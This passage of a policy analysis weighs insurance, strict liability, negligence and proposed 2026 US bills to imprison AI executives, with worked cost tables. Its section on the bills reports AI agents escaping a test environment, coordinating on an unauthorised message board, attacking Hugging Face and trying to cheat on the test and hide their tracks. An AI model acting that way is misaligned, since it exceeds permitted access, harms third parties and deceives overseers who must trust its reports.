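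Insurers he spoke to might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the amount insured, but he expects the market to fail well below $2bn. He therefore wants either developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or the government to make insurers offer cover jointly. The American nuclear industry has precedents for both. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its prices partly on what the inspectors find.

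The amount of cover limits the precautions an insurer would demand. The example firm's $10bn precaution would cut the insurer's expected payments by only $16m with $2bn of cover and $160m with $20bn, so the insurer would have no reason to insist on it. The insurer might insist on cheaper measures that developers neglect in their hurry to release models, such as thorough testing, and these could be valuable.

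Trout has also suggested that the government insure disasters too large for the market, at a price that reflects each company's risk. This comes much closer to replacing prison, because the example firm would have to pay in advance and its precaution would cut a fair premium by $80bn. Prison might then be necessary only for executives who lied to the insurer about the risks. But the government would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and an error of half a percentage point would change the premium by $50bn.

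### Strict liability or negligence

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed making liability easier to prove. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises its model bill, under which frontier developers would be strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. A developer that published a model for others to modify would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, and could not use contracts to shift the cost to its customers.

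The bill does little about insolvency. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the whole sum from any one of them, but unrelated rivals would owe nothing. The bill exempts infrastructure providers, so a rich company that only rented computing power to the developer would owe nothing either. The summary lists no requirement to hold insurance or capital. If courts could establish causation, a rule like this could make prison largely unnecessary for harms between $1bn and what a developer can pay, which for Anthropic may now exceed $100bn. The rule would leave the example firm's saving from the precaution at $4bn.

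Ramakrishnan defends negligence instead, partly because of insolvency. Strict liability gave the example firm no reason to limit a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Negligence gives a company some reason to do so, because releasing a model that risks $1tn of harm rather than one that risks $5tn may persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. He adds that a company's lawyers can then tell its leaders that following best practice offers some protection from ruin, which they could not say under strict liability.

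He also gives an example of a developer with $5bn in assets that might cause $200bn of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The costs to society and to the company in the table below follow from his figures. The last column assumes that courts require the comprehensive programme, which is best for society.

| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Cost to society | Cost to the company, strict liability | Cost to the company, negligence |
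|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m |

The company chooses the basic programme under either rule. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would choose it, because spending $50m would remove all its liability. A less demanding standard would therefore lead the company to take more care. Ramakrishnan recognises that the incentive depends on how closely courts' judgements follow the reduction in risk, but even perfect judgement is not enough for a company this poor.

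Negligence liability would make prison unnecessary at the example firm only if the firm had at least $1tn to lose and knew in advance that taking the precaution would protect it in court. Anthropic's market value is just above $1tn.

Weil prefers strict liability because he thinks negligence law cannot cover harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious risk nobody can control may itself be negligent. He found no case in which a developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Strict liability would also make developers pay for misuse even when releasing a model did more good than harm, for instance by helping many more people defend computer networks than attack them.

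### After the money has gone

In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed safety rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that liability alone would not be enough.

One of his reasons is how a company might behave between a disaster and the judgment. If it expects to owe more than it owns, it loses nothing more by causing a second disaster, but a large risk that pays off might save it. An AI developer might rush out a more powerful model, for example. A negligence rule reduces this temptation a little, because the company may still hope to win its case and would not want to look reckless to the jury.

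Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent experts to look for the danger, or had skipped a safeguard that a similar developer used. Personal liability would reach the fortunes some leaders hold outside the company, and the fines-first rule favours using it before prison. He doubts that any such change would be enough.

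The threat of prison could still deter a bankrupt developer's leaders when none of these payments would, unless the first disaster had already exposed them to the maximum sentence.

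## Bills to imprison AI executives, 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American legislators proposed laws that could send the leaders of AI companies to prison, in response to that summer's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI reported that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment and attacked the platform. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarised both accounts.

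The agents were trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks, according to Slabe. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than suing, which Slabe thought a rational choice for a smaller firm that depends on the rest of the industry.

No criminal offence clearly fit either. A person who had done what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person. American law holds a company liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, but an AI agent is not an employee.

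### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office said the break-ins had prompted the bill and complained that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover its own.

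The bill would ban anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026), the bill defines this as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that could easily be modified to do so.

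The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than that amount pose systemic risks, and outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above the threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

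Under the bill described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could people acting on their own. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. Prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive meant to break the law, but an honest oversight would not be enough to convict.

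The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. Attempted violations would count too. The sponsors want companies to face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. Their summary does not define the term, but Tom's Guide reported that companies could lose their authorization to operate. In their press release, carried in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors compare the 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

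Tom's Guide reported after the bill was introduced that it was still in committee. It faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

By 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to two groups, each under conditions that MeriTalk describes.

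An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. As MeriTalk describes this rule, the agent itself must be reckless, and it is not obvious what that means for software. A court might consider what a careful person would have done in the agent's place, or which risks the operator knew about. These tests could give different answers when an agent does something its operator had no reason to expect.

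A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. "Reason to know" is closer to negligence than to recklessness, which makes it easier to prove, and an executive could not avoid liability by staying uninformed.

Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or face prison. The sentences would presumably follow the existing Act. Under that Act, a first offence of recklessly damaging computers carries up to five years in prison if, for example, it causes at least $5,000 of losses within a year or injures somebody. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

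Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules, so either bill would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first.

### Accomplices and companies

A proposal in Florida relies on the state's older law of aiding and abetting. Someone who helps another person commit a crime, and means the crime to happen, can be punished as if he had committed it himself. This could apply to a developer that deliberately helped a criminal, but it would be hard to use against one that was merely careless, because selling a product that some customers misuse does not show an intention to help them. It would not cover the Hugging Face attack either, since no human criminal carried it out.

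Slabe published his proposal in August, before the text of either federal bill was published. He took the structure from a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation criminally liable if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Under his proposal, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Using a system internally would count as deployment, so the offence would cover an agent that escaped from a test.

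Courts could convict only the company, which could defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because it holds the evidence.

Slabe considered a simpler fix, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, that would treat the conduct of a company's AI systems as the company's own. Slabe objected that this would ignore the quality of the company's safeguards. Diamantis would also have courts infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which Slabe thought prosecutors might struggle to prove.

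### How the designs differ

The table compares the four designs on the points that decide whether a penalty deters.

| | Sanders–Casar | Hawley–Murphy | Aiding and abetting | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is punished | Company decision-makers, other individuals and the company | Operators and developers of agents, including, Murphy says, company heads | Anyone who helps the criminal | The company |
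| Trigger | Breaking the ban or the pause, or trying to | Hacking by an AI agent | A crime by somebody else | Harm by an AI system above a threshold |
| Chance of punishment | Depends on inspections | Depends on tracing the attack | Low, because intention is hard to prove | Higher for visible harm |
| Is money taken first? | Courts could use fines, forfeiture and prison together | Damages and prison are both available | No | Yes, since a company cannot serve a sentence |
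| Does the penalty rise with harm? | One 20-year maximum | In steps, if it follows existing law, with five years available from $5,000 of loss | It follows the criminal's offence | Slabe leaves the size of the fine open |
| Mental state | Recklessness | Knowingly running a reckless agent, or having reason to know of the danger | Intention | None, but reasonable precautions are a defence |

The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one of the four that could punish a company's leaders even if its dangerous system had not yet hurt anybody. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a decision caused a disaster, a requirement that is one of the main obstacles under Britain's offence of causing a bank to fail.

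The bill's weakness is its single maximum sentence. An executive who secretly trains a system using 10^25 operations during the pause could face 20 years, and so could one who builds a system capable of overthrowing the government. Judges could give the first a much shorter sentence, but separate maximums would guide them better. Under a single maximum, an executive who has already broken the pause may conclude he has little more to lose by going further.

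The Hawley–Murphy bill has the same problem if it keeps the existing penalty steps, because an attack that causes $5,000 in losses and one that causes billions could carry the same five years. Its sponsors would do better to reserve some of the penalty for attacks on hospitals and power grids, and for operators who learn that their agents are attacking someone and do not stop them.

The chance of punishment under a hacking offence also depends heavily on what companies report. Anthropic found its three intrusions through its own review, which could provide evidence for prosecuting its leaders under the Hawley–Murphy bill. Slabe cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena's conclusion that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anybody to report even the Hugging Face attack. A bill that threatened prison without requiring such reports, or without reducing penalties for companies that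 made them, would give executives a reason to stop looking for intrusions. The FRONTIER Act, which Slabe also mentions, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would not itself imprison anyone, but it would make the threat of prosecution more credible.

### Which design would change an executive's choice

The example firm gains $6bn by skipping its $10bn precaution, so an executive with 5% of the shares gains $300m and a hired manager with 0.1% gains $6m. As before, each would pay $50m to avoid a year in prison.

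If the new department made the precaution a condition of the firm's charter, and inspectors caught and punished its absence 30% of the time, a 20-year sentence would exactly offset the 5% owner's gain, as calculated earlier. That sentence would be far longer than needed to deter the manager.

For the Hawley–Murphy bill, the example assumes that the precaution also stops the firm's agents from breaking into other companies' systems. Without it, there is a 20% chance of a break-in that does $100m of damage. Prosecutors convict the responsible executive after half of such break-ins, so skipping the precaution gives him a 10% chance of up to five years in prison, which costs him $25m on average. The last row of the table shows a law that imposes 20 years, but only after a $10tn disaster, and again assumes a conviction half the time.

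| Design | Chance of prison if the executive skips the precaution | Sentence in money | Expected sanction | Owner of 5% | Manager with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar, with the precaution as a condition of the charter | 30% | $1bn | $300m | Indifferent | Buys it |
| Hawley–Murphy, with a five-year maximum | 10% | $250m | $25m | Skips it | Buys it |
| Twenty years, only after a $10tn disaster | 0.5% | $1bn | $5m | Skips it | Skips it |

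These figures assume that an executive who pays for the precaution is safe from conviction and that a court imposes the longest sentence. A very rich founder may also be willing to pay far more than $50m to avoid a year in prison. The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. A modest sentence for frequent, visible break-ins deters the manager more than a long sentence for a disaster that will probably never happen.

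Fining the company can also remove the owner's incentive to skip the precaution. If inspectors catch the omission 30% of the time, a $20bn fine would on average cancel the firm's $6bn gain, and the firm can easily pay it. No shareholder, including the 5% owner, would then be better off for the omission. Dissolving the firm would deter him even more, but it could destroy a valuable business, whereas a fine only transfers money. Under the fines-first rule, the bill should therefore rely on large fines or forfeiture of shares before dissolving a company or imprisoning anyone.

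Slabe's offence could work the same way. With a 10% chance of conviction, a fine of $60bn would make the firm prefer the precaution. That is 600 times the $100m of damage, so a court might well find it excessive, and a legislature would have to set a maximum that high in the statute. A fine proportional to the damage would have almost no effect.

Prison is more useful when financial penalties cannot outweigh the gain, but it may still fail to deter. If a banned superintelligent system would be worth $5tn to the example firm if it went undetected, the firm's 5% owner would stand to gain $250bn. If the government found it, he would lose the system and his $25bn of shares. He would go ahead unless the chance of discovery exceeded about 91%, and adding the money equivalent of 20 years in prison would barely change that figure. Prison would deter him only if he valued his freedom much more highly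 than the calculation assumes, or if he did not care about money. Both are plausible for the founder of an AI company, but neither is certain.

### The case for personal liability

The sponsors of both bills argue that companies will not control their systems without an outside threat. Sanders's office noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell short, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. A company that stops alone may lose customers to its rivals, but a law would make such promises binding on all companies at once.

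Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, supported the Sanders–Casar bill in statements the Los Angeles Times quoted. Scholz, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. If he is right, a penalty could work only if it came before the harm.

Hawley wants the law to treat AI agents as products, so that a company is liable for the damage if one crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. His argument does not depend on catastrophe. He said his bill would give companies "every incentive" to keep their products safe. The example firm shows that this is an overstatement, since liability gives a large shareholder enough incentive only if the penalty is large and likely enough. Hawley also opposes exempting AI companies from competition law so that they can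 collaborate, and Friedman's proposal for shared liability would need that exemption.

Giorgos Tsetis, who has invested in Anthropic and xAI and used to run a hair-growth supplement company, argues for personal liability from his own experience in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He wrote that being legally responsible for the supplements kept him awake, and that this was good for the company. His staff tested what was on a safety checklist, but his personal liability made him worry about what the list left out. He also thinks it earned customers' trust, so he doubts that personal liability would stifle AI.

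He draws on the experience of one founder whose company succeeded, and customers who fell ill from a supplement could often have identified the product. But his comparison with financial law is strong. American executives can already go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying false accounts, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. It is hard to explain why a chief executive should face prison for a false statement about revenue but not for one about the danger of a model.

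Tsetis would penalize only leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems from regulators. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. Under the fines-first rule, it should be civil until the leader can no longer pay.

Dean Baker argues in Resilience that prosecutors could use existing laws. He favours sensible regulation in principle but doubts that the current administration would run an AI agency well, or that its Justice Department would prosecute AI companies in the public interest. He would therefore rely on state prosecutors and private lawsuits. States have already begun to act, though not with criminal charges. Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection laws on 24 August, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls.

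State prosecution has another advantage as a deterrent because a president can pardon federal crimes but not state ones. An executive who expects friends in Washington to protect him would have to take a state prosecutor more seriously. The difficulty is finding a crime to charge. Existing offences may suit a company that knowingly falsified drug trial data, but Slabe's analysis suggests that they do not fit an AI agent that acts on its own.

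### The case against the bills

Opponents of the Sanders–Casar bill object that it would cover far more than future superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use had the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' statements give this some support. They said models could already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI, and Casar said the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI. Tom's Guide, however, reported that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

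The objection is strongest when the penalty is prison. It is unclear how a company would know that a model outperformed people in "most" tasks, because that depends on which tasks it counts. A system might pass that point during training, before anyone had tested it. An executive facing 20 years in prison would stay well below the line, and companies might give up useful systems that were far below it. The recklessness requirement protects someone who sincerely thought his system was legal, but it also gives him a reason not to test it. A department could solve much of this problem by telling companies in advance which tests to run and which results would make a system illegal.

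Trump objects that new restrictions could hinder American technology. The Los Angeles Times mentioned competition from China as part of the same debate. A ban in one country could hand the market to developers elsewhere, who might be no more careful. The sponsors would respond by seeking international agreements and using export controls. Without these measures, the bill would remove the danger posed by American companies but not by foreign ones, and some American developers might move abroad, beyond the reach of the threatened prison sentence. Moving would be harder for a company that depends on American data centres, customers and staff than staying out of India was for Warren Anderson.

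A ban could give up very large benefits. Suppose the example firm's system would be worth $50bn to the firm and its customers. Without the precaution, the system causes $100bn of expected harm, so it leaves society $50bn worse off. With the precaution, which costs the firm $10bn, the expected harm falls to $20bn, so the system leaves society $20bn better off.

| | Benefit of the system | Precaution | Expected harm | Net result for society |
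|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law, and the firm skips the precaution | $50bn | $0 | $100bn | −$50bn |
| The law enforces the precaution | $50bn | $10bn | $20bn | +$20bn |
| The law bans the system | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A ban is better than doing nothing but worse than enforcing the precaution. If nobody knew of a precaution that worked, a ban would be the best policy unless the system was worth more than $100bn. The dispute over the Sanders–Casar bill is therefore partly about whether anyone can make superintelligence safe enough. Its sponsors think nobody can control such systems now, and would keep the ban permanent even if that changed.

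The pause on less capable systems is harder to justify in this way, because it would stop careful and careless developers alike. Suppose ten companies are working above the threshold. One resembles the example firm without its precaution, and the other nine are each doing safe work worth $10bn. Stopping all ten would prevent a $50bn loss but give up $90bn of benefits, at least until the department was ready. A short pause might only delay most of those benefits, but a long one could lose many of them, and a president who opposed the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant.

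Slabe makes a related argument against criminal liability without fault. The law usually applies strict liability to activities with a narrow purpose, such as transporting nuclear waste, so society loses little if some of them are discouraged. AI has far more uses, and convicting careful laboratories along with careless ones would deter work that society wants. He adds that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

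His objection applies to the "reasonable safeguards" in the Hawley–Murphy bill, but not to a law that imprisons only executives who skipped a precaution the rules clearly required. An agent that can break into a hospital's network could also find the weakness so that the hospital can repair it. Because a developer could not be sure which safeguards a jury would later think reasonable, it might withhold such an agent from people who defend networks. If regulators published a list of adequate safeguards and protected developers who adopted them, executives would have less reason to abandon this work and would know which omissions could send them to prison.
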